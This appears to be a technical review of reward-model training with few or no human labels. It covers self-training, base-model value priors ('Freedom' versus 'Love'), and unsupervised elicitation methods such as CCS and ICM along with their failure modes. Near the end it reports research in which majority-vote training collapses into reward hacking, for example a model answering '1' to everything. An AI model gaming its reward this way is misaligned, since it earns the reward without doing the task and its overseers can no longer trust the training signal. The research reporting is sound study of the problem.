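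Kim and colleagues tried a similar reward in one round of SPA. Choosing answers by the current model's probability alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.6 to 12.8 percent. Their usual method, which compares that probability with the starting model's, raised it to 15.1 percent.

### Robots with a known goal

Simulated robots allow a more independent test, because the simulator defines success. *SURF* tested self-training on tasks such as walking and opening a window. A program used the task's true reward to compare short clips of the robot's behavior, and a reward model learned from those comparisons. The unlabeled data was other pairs of clips from the robot's past behavior.

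On the window task, 400 labeled comparisons were enough for the robot to do as well as one trained directly on the true reward. The same method without pseudo-labels or data augmentation needed about 2,500. Pseudo-labels also helped on their own in an experiment with the walking robot that separated the two additions. These gains, unlike a higher score from GPT-4, show that the robots became better at the intended task.

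SURF also used a much stricter confidence threshold than SSRM, 0.99 or 0.999 instead of 0.8. Performance on the walking task was worse with a threshold of 0.95. It also fell slightly when each batch contained seven unlabeled pairs per labeled pair instead of four, possibly because the reward model overfit to the unlabeled pairs.

Two features of these experiments probably made self-training safer than it would be with human preferences. The labels came from a program that applied one fixed standard without error. The program also kept supplying new labels during training for pairs on which three reward models disagreed. Those labels could correct many early errors before they spread, but not errors that all three models shared.

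### "Human" labels from a language model

SPA and the main SSPO experiments both use UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 comparisons. Its ratings come from GPT-4, and the 2024 version of the paper that introduced it has "scaled AI feedback" in its title. However, Kim and colleagues describe its labels as human annotations, and Lee and colleagues describe their labeled pairs as human comparisons.

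In those experiments, GPT-4 supplied the original labels, the model in training supplied the pseudo-labels, and a version of GPT-4 judged the results. They can show that a small sample of GPT-4's preferences helps a model considerably in producing responses that GPT-4 rates highly. Human preferences may be harder to learn, because people disagree with one another and make different kinds of mistakes. Using GPT-4 as the judge may also inflate the scores, since language models that act as judges tend to favor models similar to themselves, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026).

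He and colleagues used a mix of eight data collections, including UltraFeedback but also HH-RLHF, in which people chose between two answers. RewardBench doesn't show whether self-training preserved those people's preferences, because its comparisons are separate from the training data.

A more direct test would be to hold back some human comparisons from the same collection and measure how often the model agrees with them before and after self-training. He and colleagues did something close to this and found that Gemma gave higher probabilities to the correct labels, but they reported the result for all the data together. Separate results for HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback would show whether the model came to agree more with people or only with GPT-4.

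## How much of a reward model's values comes from pretraining?

Every reward model starts as a language model that already assigns some answers higher probability than others. SSPO uses those probabilities directly as the reward, while an ordinary reward model learns a new scoring layer from labels. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on the same comparisons and found that traces of the base models' preferences can remain even after tens of thousands of labels.

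### Scoring every one-word answer

Their main tool is exhaustive token search, which *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Researchers give the reward model a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those based on Google's Gemma 2. Because the model scores every token, the ranking doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thought to test.

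One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how differently pairs of models ranked tokens.

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues measured the difference with a word list from psychology. The list has agency words, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). It contains stems such as "achiev", which they completed by hand to get 963 words, 162 of them nouns. They had the ten reward models score the nouns as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

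On prompts for the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On prompts for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply gave certain words high scores would have ranked them higher on both kinds of prompt, so the reversal suggests the scores reflect something closer to a value.

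The groups' average rankings were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d*). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than a random ranking from the lower group about 61 percent of the time. The preferences are also relative, since the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Llama-based model still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For a Gemma-based model, the averages were five communion words and no agency words.

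A second word list, which covers five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect how the models score certain words regardless of the question.

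This comparison can't establish that the base model is the cause, because the models also differ in size, developer and training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have at most 8 billion.

### The same difference in the base models

If reward models inherit these preferences, the base models should have them too. Christian and colleagues looked at the log probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher for the best thing and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and again the pattern reversed for the worst thing. The difference appeared both in the versions that had only been pretrained and in the instruction-tuned versions, which are also trained to follow requests.

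They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. Suppose a developer trains a base model to earn a high reward *r* while penalizing it for moving away from where it started. The best possible result gives answer *y* to prompt *x* the probability

π_new(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

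*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π_new(*y* | *x*) / π_base(*y* | *x*)] + β log Z(*x*)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The formula works for any two language models that can give the same answers, even if neither was trained from the other. It gives the implicit reward that would turn the first model into the second.

For example, suppose Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 20 percent and "Freedom" 10 percent, and Llama gives them 10 and 20 percent. With β = 1, and leaving out the term shared by both words, the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is log 2, or 0.69, for "Freedom" and −0.69 for "Love". For this gap of 1.39, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 80 percent chance that "Freedom" is preferred to "Love".

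Very unlikely tokens cause trouble for this measure. If a fragment of computer code has a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama, its implicit reward is 6.9, ten times that of "Freedom", though neither model would ever give that answer. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

½(*p* + *q*) · (log *q* − log *p*)

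Here *p* is the probability under the first model and *q* is the probability under the second. "Freedom" now scores 0.10 and the code fragment about 0.000003. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure ranked all ten words at the top, but so did some of the alternative measures they tried.

In the real comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" scored highest among the more than 85,000 tokens the models share. Only a formatting symbol scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

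The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. Larger models may differ more in their values, but because the measure depends on probabilities, the gap would also grow if larger models put more of their probability on their top answer.

### Same labels, different base models

For a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Both models made two passes over the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss and settings. After every 1,000 updates, the team saved a copy of each model and used it to score every token in the vocabulary.

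The gap was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the next few, and stabilized without closing about a third of the way through training. By update 4,000 of 9,578, a random pair of tokens was already in its final order about 88 percent of the time for the Llama-based model and 93 percent for the Gemma-based one.

The labels moved the two models toward each other. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its scores for "accuracy" and "decision".

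Further runs used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The source of the pairs made little difference, but using about 100,000 of them largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. More pairs also meant more updates, but updates alone probably don't explain the result, because the gap had hardly changed over the last two thirds of the earlier run.

A reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favored communion even more than Gemma's did. Its gap with Llama's did not narrow during training on the 77,000 pairs and, if anything, widened. Even with 106,000 pairs, the Qwen-based model did not converge with the other two. The number of labels needed to overcome a prior therefore depends on the base model.

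These runs tracked only one prompt, about the greatest thing ever, and produced only one reward model for each combination of base model and data, so chance could account for some of the differences. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training every parameter might remove more of the base model's influence.

One-word answers are also an unusual test, since people normally compare whole paragraphs. In the 2025 study, a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar patterns. *One Bias After Another* also cites evidence that reward models rank ordinary answers slightly higher on average when they were written by language models from the same family.

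### What identical labels can and cannot prove

Since both reward models were trained on the same labels, the difference between them must come from their base models. Pretraining text, Meta's and Google's instruction tuning, network size and tokenization could all contribute. Pretraining text is the most likely main source, because the versions with only pretraining already showed the same pattern.

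But the experiment doesn't show which reward model is wrong. Probably no labeler ever chose between "love" and "freedom" as the greatest thing, and people would disagree if asked. Christian and colleagues compared reward models with rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers rank people, things and ideas that have Wikipedia pages, but the people who label answers might well choose differently from those volunteers.

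Much of the gap may therefore come from the prior filling in what the labels left open, which is not an override. The labels must have influenced how the models treated these words, even if only indirectly, because the two models moved toward each other. Showing an override would require pairs in which people clearly favored one value, and a second run with those labels reversed.

### A training term that preserves text generation

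Some reward models keep part of the original training task. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, started from the concern that a new, randomly initialized scoring layer can distort what the network learned in pretraining. They kept the base model's output layer for predicting text alongside the scoring layer and trained both together:

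total loss = (1 − α) × label loss + α × text loss

Both layers use the same internal features, so the text loss stops training from changing those features in ways that would ruin text prediction. By default, the text loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the answer that won each comparison. Like pretraining, this is a text-prediction task, but the labels determine which answer the model learns to predict.

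The method improved accuracy, especially with few labels. These are the results, in percent, for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The first test set resembles the training data, and the other two do not.

| Training | Pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer only | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Label loss | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
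| Label loss and text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Label loss | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Label loss and text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With the text loss, training on 40,000 pairs gave better results on the two unfamiliar test sets than training on 400,000 pairs without it. Training only the scoring layer gave the lowest accuracy on every set (first row), so the features still had to change.

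The text loss also helped when Yang and colleagues flipped a random quarter of the labels. They used each reward model to pick the best of several answers and to train a language model, then scored the resulting answers with a larger reward model that had supplied the original labels. As optimization continued, answers got worse under ordinary reward models but not under those trained with the text loss.

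Keeping a model close to its pretrained features makes it harder for wrong labels to mislead it, but may also make it harder for correct labels to change it. Yang and colleagues trained Llama- and Gemma-based models this way on about 632,000 pairs, then used ordinary training on the 77,000 pairs from the controlled experiment. When Christian and colleagues tested these models, they still found a striking gap between agency and communion, although training on about 100,000 pairs had largely closed it in their own runs.

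The text loss is a plausible reason, but these models also differed in training data and settings from the ones Christian and colleagues trained. Christian and colleagues write that separating the causes would take more targeted experiments. The obvious experiment is to train Llama- and Gemma-based models on the same pairs with several values of α, including zero. If the text loss is responsible, the gap should grow with α.

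### Labels with little to do with values

A simpler explanation for lasting differences is that ordinary preference data contains little information about values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked language models' answers to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, using GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. It found that the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF usually take nearly the same stance and differ instead in style, such as length or tone. Training on these datasets left the models' stances almost unchanged.

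Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, had a much larger effect. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on another collection, Alpaca, it became more supportive of immigration. So a model's values before preference training also depend on which answers it learned to imitate. An instruction-tuned base model has already been through that stage.

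Bhatia and colleagues then created pairs with a clear contrast. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had another language model write one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They made two versions of the data, one with the supportive answer marked as preferred and one with the labels reversed.

The outcome depended on the algorithm. DPO strengthened a stance the model already had but moved the model only partway toward the opposite one. PPO, which trains a language model on a reward model's scores, barely changed the model's stances. On immigration, the share of supportive answers after PPO changed by 0 points when the preference data favored support and fell by 2 points when the data favored opposition.

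The PPO result is close to an override, because the model took nearly the same stance whichever answers the labels favored. The likely reason is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, since a smaller penalty allowed larger changes. A reward model trained on the same pairs might still have learned the intended preference. In ordinary practice, the base model's values can therefore affect the trained model in two ways, through the reward model's scores and through this penalty. If a starting model favors "Freedom" over "Love" by two to one and the reward gap adds another factor of two, the trained model will favor "Freedom" by four to one.

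Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between training methods in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They first fine-tuned copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, so that some copies nearly always sided with Democrats and others with Republicans. After a second round of fine-tuning on an even mixture, every copy sided with each party about equally often. DPO on an even mixture left each copy close to its starting point, and strongly partisan copies became balanced only when a clear majority of the DPO examples came from the other side.

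The DPO loss explains why. Take one question with two possible answers, A and B, and suppose a share *s* of the comparisons favor A. Imitation has its lowest loss when the model gives A the probability *s*, wherever it started. DPO has its lowest loss when

log-odds of A after training = log-odds of A before training + (1/β) · log(*s* / (1 − *s*))

When the labels are evenly split, the last term is zero and the model's probabilities don't change. If the model starts with a 90 percent probability for A and β is 0.5, that probability falls to 50 percent only when three quarters of the comparisons favor B.

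The Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model has no such starting term. For a pair that people have judged many times, the loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the share of votes, whatever the base model. A base model's preferences can therefore persist only where training stops early, where the network can't fit the labels, or where the labels don't determine the answer. This makes gaps in the labels an especially likely explanation for the difference between "Love" and "Freedom".

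### Honesty, kindness and the base model

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, reached a similar conclusion to Christian and colleagues using a different kind of test. In each scenario, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on something they made, such as a cake. The language model is told how many stars the speaker would really give the cake and picks one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not terrible".

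A statistical model of polite speech then estimates how much weight the replies give to three aims: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues applied it throughout the preference training of a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with two data sets and two algorithms.

The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, much as they did in the reward models. Qwen gave more weight to conveying the truth than Llama did, and neither data set removed that difference. But both models put more weight on the truth after training on UltraFeedback, whose ratings reward truthfulness, and generally more on the listener's feelings after training on HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness.

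One measure, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, did converge under PPO, ending near 0.7 for both models and both data sets. This may be because all the PPO runs used the same reward model. That reward model is based on Llama 3 and is one of the ten in Christian and colleagues' comparison, so its scores may have passed on some of Llama's values to Qwen.

### Can a model drift back toward pretraining?

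*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned language models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a tendency it calls elasticity, so labels that change a model's behavior may not change it permanently. The paper's theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. When the model is trained on a small amount of new data, its fit to each older data set worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that set's size. Dolma has about 50,000 times as many tokens as the preference collection from Wang and colleagues, so the fit to a collection of that size would worsen roughly 50,000 times as fast as the fit to Dolma.

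That figure is only an illustration, because the theorem ignores constant factors, assumes a particular distribution for the data, and describes a model that fits all the data sets at once. Real training goes through them one after another, and the order could matter a great deal.

Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but lost that tendency faster during the negative training. The researchers found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers, and it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples cause much more of this reversal than others.

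These results have other possible explanations. A model that starts out more positive has more room to become negative, and training on negative reviews makes a model write more negatively whether or not anything pulls it back toward pretraining. Training on neutral text would better distinguish these effects from such a pull.

These experiments also used models that write text, so they offer only indirect evidence about reward models. For a direct test, researchers could take the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models whose gap had nearly closed after about 100,000 pairs, train both briefly on comparisons unrelated to values, such as which of two programs runs correctly, and then repeat the token search. If elasticity applies to reward models, the gap between the two models on "Freedom" and "Love" should widen again.

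## What does a model learn when consistency takes the place of labels?

In unsupervised elicitation, researchers try to use what a language model learned in pretraining by requiring its judgments to be consistent, without giving it any human labels. They hope that the model already has some internal representation of what is true or helpful, and that judgments based on it will fit together better than others. Because no labels are involved, these experiments show what the unlabeled part of training favors on its own.

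### A loss built on contradiction

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations (the numbers inside the network) that each one produces. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the final word alone no longer separates the two groups. A small classifier called a probe uses the results to estimate the probability that each statement is true, without changing the language model.

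If the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of *p*⁺ and the "No" statement a probability of *p*⁻, the loss is

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller probability toward zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Swapping them gives the same loss, so training can't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the interpretation that scored higher on the test questions, which required a little label information.

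Across five language models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7 percent. In another test, misleading prompts that contained wrong answers lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent but did not lower CCS's accuracy.

Burns and colleagues argued that CCS works because few other features in a language model are as consistent as truth. But they also got 70.1 percent accuracy with principal component analysis (PCA), which has no consistency term and simply finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most.

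### Other features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. For example, suppose a probe sets *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 when a question has an even number of words, and does the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, even though the probe's answers depend only on the word count.

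A second proof covers less extreme probabilities, using a slightly corrected loss that treats values near 0 and 1 alike. If a probe answers correctly, replacing both of its probabilities with one minus their value on any chosen questions reverses its answers to those questions but doesn't change the loss. Therefore, every possible set of answers has a probe with the same loss as the correct one.

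These proofs show that such probes exist, but training might never find them. To see which probes training does find, Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA separated the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

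In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and attributed a random opinion to her, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the statement. A model trained to follow instructions was less easily affected, but the same effect appeared when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

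In a third experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except those about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes adopted her wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics, so a check that left out companies would have missed the errors.

Probes trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. Training on consistency picked up other features because they were more salient, meaning easier to find without labels. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extra consistency rules would solve this, since a language model also represents what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. The same problem would arise with preferences, because a rule that always favors the longer answer is consistent whichever order the two answers are in.

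### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. In their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a pretrained model labels a set of statements true or false, and it should be able to predict each label from all the others. A set of labels gets the score

α × Σ log P(labelᵢ | statementᵢ, all other labels) − contradictions

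Mutual predictability is a sum with one term for each labeled statement. To calculate a term, the researchers put the other labeled statements in the prompt and measure the probability that the model gives to that statement's label. For preferences, a contradiction means labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements. Two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two compare writing correct code with hacking the tests that check it, also in both directions. A pretrained model associates both honesty and correct code with harmlessness, so when the labels favor both, the model can predict each label well from the others. The table shows what the scores might be, using invented probabilities and α = 50, the researchers' starting value.

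| What the labels favor | Probability of each label | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| Lying and hacking the tests | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| All four statements true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The first two sets of labels are equally consistent. The model favors honesty only because of what it learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes coherence as a pull toward the pretrained model's prior.

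The third set scores best despite its contradictions (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice). Wen and colleagues also found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search repairs them as it runs.

The search begins with about eight randomly labeled statements. At each step it picks a statement and gives it the label that the model finds more likely, given the labels so far. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score. It accepts any change that raises the total score. If a change lowers the score by Δ, it accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and gradually falls. It accepts a 5-point drop with a probability of 61 percent at first and about 1 percent after 2,000 steps. Accepting some drops can help the search recover from a bad start. In a test that began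 with only wrong labels, accuracy fell moderately.

### Preferences without preference labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on preferences using Alpaca, a collection of requests that each have two answers. One person labeled each training pair, and a majority vote of four people set the label for each of the 933 test pairs. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 68.0 percent accuracy after training on ICM's labels and 65.5 percent after training on the single human labels. Labels from GPT-4o gave 65.2 percent, and a CCS probe reached 53.0 percent.

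ICM never used the human choices, so its labels would have been the same if everyone had chosen the opposite. The model's labels matched the majority's choices because its prior already favored them. Training on single judgments may have done slightly worse because each one reflects an individual's mistakes and tastes, which a majority vote of four people partly averages out.

The team then used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers with a faster version of ICM. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. The two assistants did about equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

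Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus judged this comparison. It may have inherited similar preferences from its base model and so favored the assistant trained without human labels. The result is good evidence that ICM can train a capable assistant, but weaker evidence that people would like the two assistants equally.

Human labels had a clearer advantage in tests of the reward models themselves. With Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM on 5,000 pairs reached 79 percent on RewardBench, which was better than training on 512 human labels but worse than training on 5,000. The model trained on 5,000 human labels scored about 66 percent on each of two difficult sets, mathematics and Chat Hard, where most of the other reward models scored close to chance. Human labels therefore helped most where the model's own judgment was unreliable.

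### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. They had Claude write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and they marked that poem as preferred. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

The preference is simple enough that a few hundred labels would probably teach it. But a language model's judgments of poems have nothing to do with the sun, so agreement among its labels could never reveal that preference. The same limit applies to any taste particular to one person or group. A reward model for an individual user, like those that Xu and colleagues trained, is supposed to learn what sets that user apart.

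### How much the search adds

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) compared ICM's published results with those of simpler methods. On Alpaca, putting one example with a random label in the prompt gave nearly the same accuracy as using correctly labeled examples. The model probably needed the example mainly to show what kind of task it was doing.

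Another simple method uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next and removes contradictions after each round. Across the data sets, training on the resulting labels gave 91 to 99 percent of the improvement from correct labels. ICM's detailed scoring may therefore matter less than repetition and the ban on contradictions. The ban was essential on Alpaca, where Wen and colleagues found that, without it, the search nearly always gave every statement the same label.

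The advantage of real labels grew when the training set increased from the roughly 2,000 examples in these experiments to about 30,000. Training on the correct labels then raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. Some of them fell to between 50 and 55 percent accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM with the larger training set. They suggest that a small training run mainly draws out what the model has already learned, while a large one can teach it something new.

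They also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on 256 Alpaca examples, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent, a drop that a developer without labels couldn't see and so wouldn't know to stop before.

ICM scored 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, against 92.0 percent for training on correct labels. But its consistency rule for this data set revealed part of the solution, because it required two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the listed answers include London and Saint Petersburg. Both are wrong, so the rule forces them to have the same label. A model that labels London false because it is a capital will then also label Saint Petersburg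 false, even if it has no information about that city.

### When another feature is more salient

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA and other probes, along with repeated prompting as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, on data chosen to be less favorable.

One test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation points and question marks usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. This fits the idea that salience matters, because an expert's opinion is probably more salient to the model than verb tense.

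Another test used politicians' statements and other claims from a fact-checking website. Each had one label for factual correctness and another, unrelated label for political leaning. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones when the prompt asked for political leaning, and nearly every method's answers still did when the prompt clearly asked for factual correctness.

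The third test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, a method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

½ Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

where Var is the variance and the two kinds of claims have equal weight. The ratio is close to 1 if every political claim gets about the same middling score, and ½ if the scores are spread equally over both. All the unsupervised methods stayed below 0.6, even those that ranked mathematics solutions well. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for political claims, did much better.

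*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account, also reports that repeated prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to score one side of a political dispute as higher quality, even though no labeler chose that preference.

### Labels for easy questions, consistency for hard ones

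Canavan and colleagues also combined consistency with real labels. They trained a probe on a weighted sum of an ordinary label loss on easy statements, which compared the sizes of numbers, and the CCS loss on hard, unlabeled statements. Of these tests, this one is the closest to training a reward model on a few human labels and an unlabeled term, because the total loss has the same form.

The labels didn't solve the problem. On the political statements, the combined method's answers still followed political leaning more than factual correctness, and they were too confident. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness. Canavan and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of training sometimes helps, but not reliably.

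A small calculation shows how a probe can fit every label and still follow politics. Suppose it scores a statement by adding *a* points for truth and *b* points for political leaning. Number comparisons have no political content, so the easy labels only affect *a*. On the hard statements, suppose the model's sense of truth is weak and counts for only 0.3 of its usual strength, while political leaning counts fully. Truth and politics point the same way in half of these statements. The losses for two possible probes are:

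| Probe | Label loss on easy statements | CCS loss on hard statements |
|---|---|---|
| Truth only (*a* = 3, *b* = 0) | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| Truth and politics (*a* = 3, *b* = 3) | 0.049 | 0.006 |

Both probes fit the labels equally well, so the consistency loss determines which one training selects, however small its weight. That loss is lower for the second probe because political leaning makes it more confident. Whenever truth and politics conflict on a hard statement, the second probe's answer matches the political leaning. Relying more on truth (a larger *a*) would also lower both losses, so the result depends on which feature is easier for training to strengthen.

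Labels on a few political statements where truth and politics conflict could rule out the second probe, but more labels of the original easy kind would not. The ten conflict pairs in the earlier example separated accuracy from length in the same way. This test is harsher than most reward model training, where the labeled and unlabeled answers usually come from similar requests, but it resembles cases where people can only judge the easy answers.

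The researchers also used the easy labels to weight many probes. A probe's weight rose steeply with how well it ranked the easy statements, so one with a ranking score of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. Another version used no labels and weighted probes by whether they agreed with the rest. Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that followed facts more than politics on the political statements, but they failed on the online comments.

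### Rewarding the majority answer

Agreement can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In test-time reinforcement learning, a language model answers the same problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. According to *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), training on such a reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct.

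This can still improve accuracy. Suppose the model answers three problems correctly 60, 70 and 20 percent of the time, and usually gives the same wrong answer to the third. Its average accuracy is 50 percent. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, it gets the first two right and the third wrong, and its accuracy rises to 67 percent. So the method helps when the model's most common answer is usually right.

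The gains often don't last. *M-GRPO* (2025) reports that models improved early but collapsed in longer training, and that sampling more answers per problem made this worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found the same with several rewards based on the model's own confidence. One of these, self-certainty, stayed stable however many answers the model gave, but it improved performance only a little.

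Larger samples can hurt because they make the vote more likely to match the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. If a problem has two possible answers and the model is right 40 percent of the time, a majority vote over nine attempts picks the right answer in about 27 percent of cases. With 65 attempts, this falls to about 5 percent.

Training on more problems can also hurt. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites experiments in which training was stable on up to 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking, where the model earned the reward without solving the problems. For instance, a model that answers "1" to everything always agrees with itself. The paper attributes the collapse to changes that move all answers in the same direction, such as toward a preferred format or value. These changes raise the reward on every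 problem at once, while a change that helps on one problem raises it only there. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

One remedy for collapse is a bonus for rare answers. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found that a fixed bonus prevented collapse when added before that division but not after it. A likely reason is that the division increases the penalty for minority answers as agreement grows. A minority answer gets −3 when 90 percent of the answers agree and about −10 when 99 percent do, so a fixed bonus added afterward becomes too small to matter.

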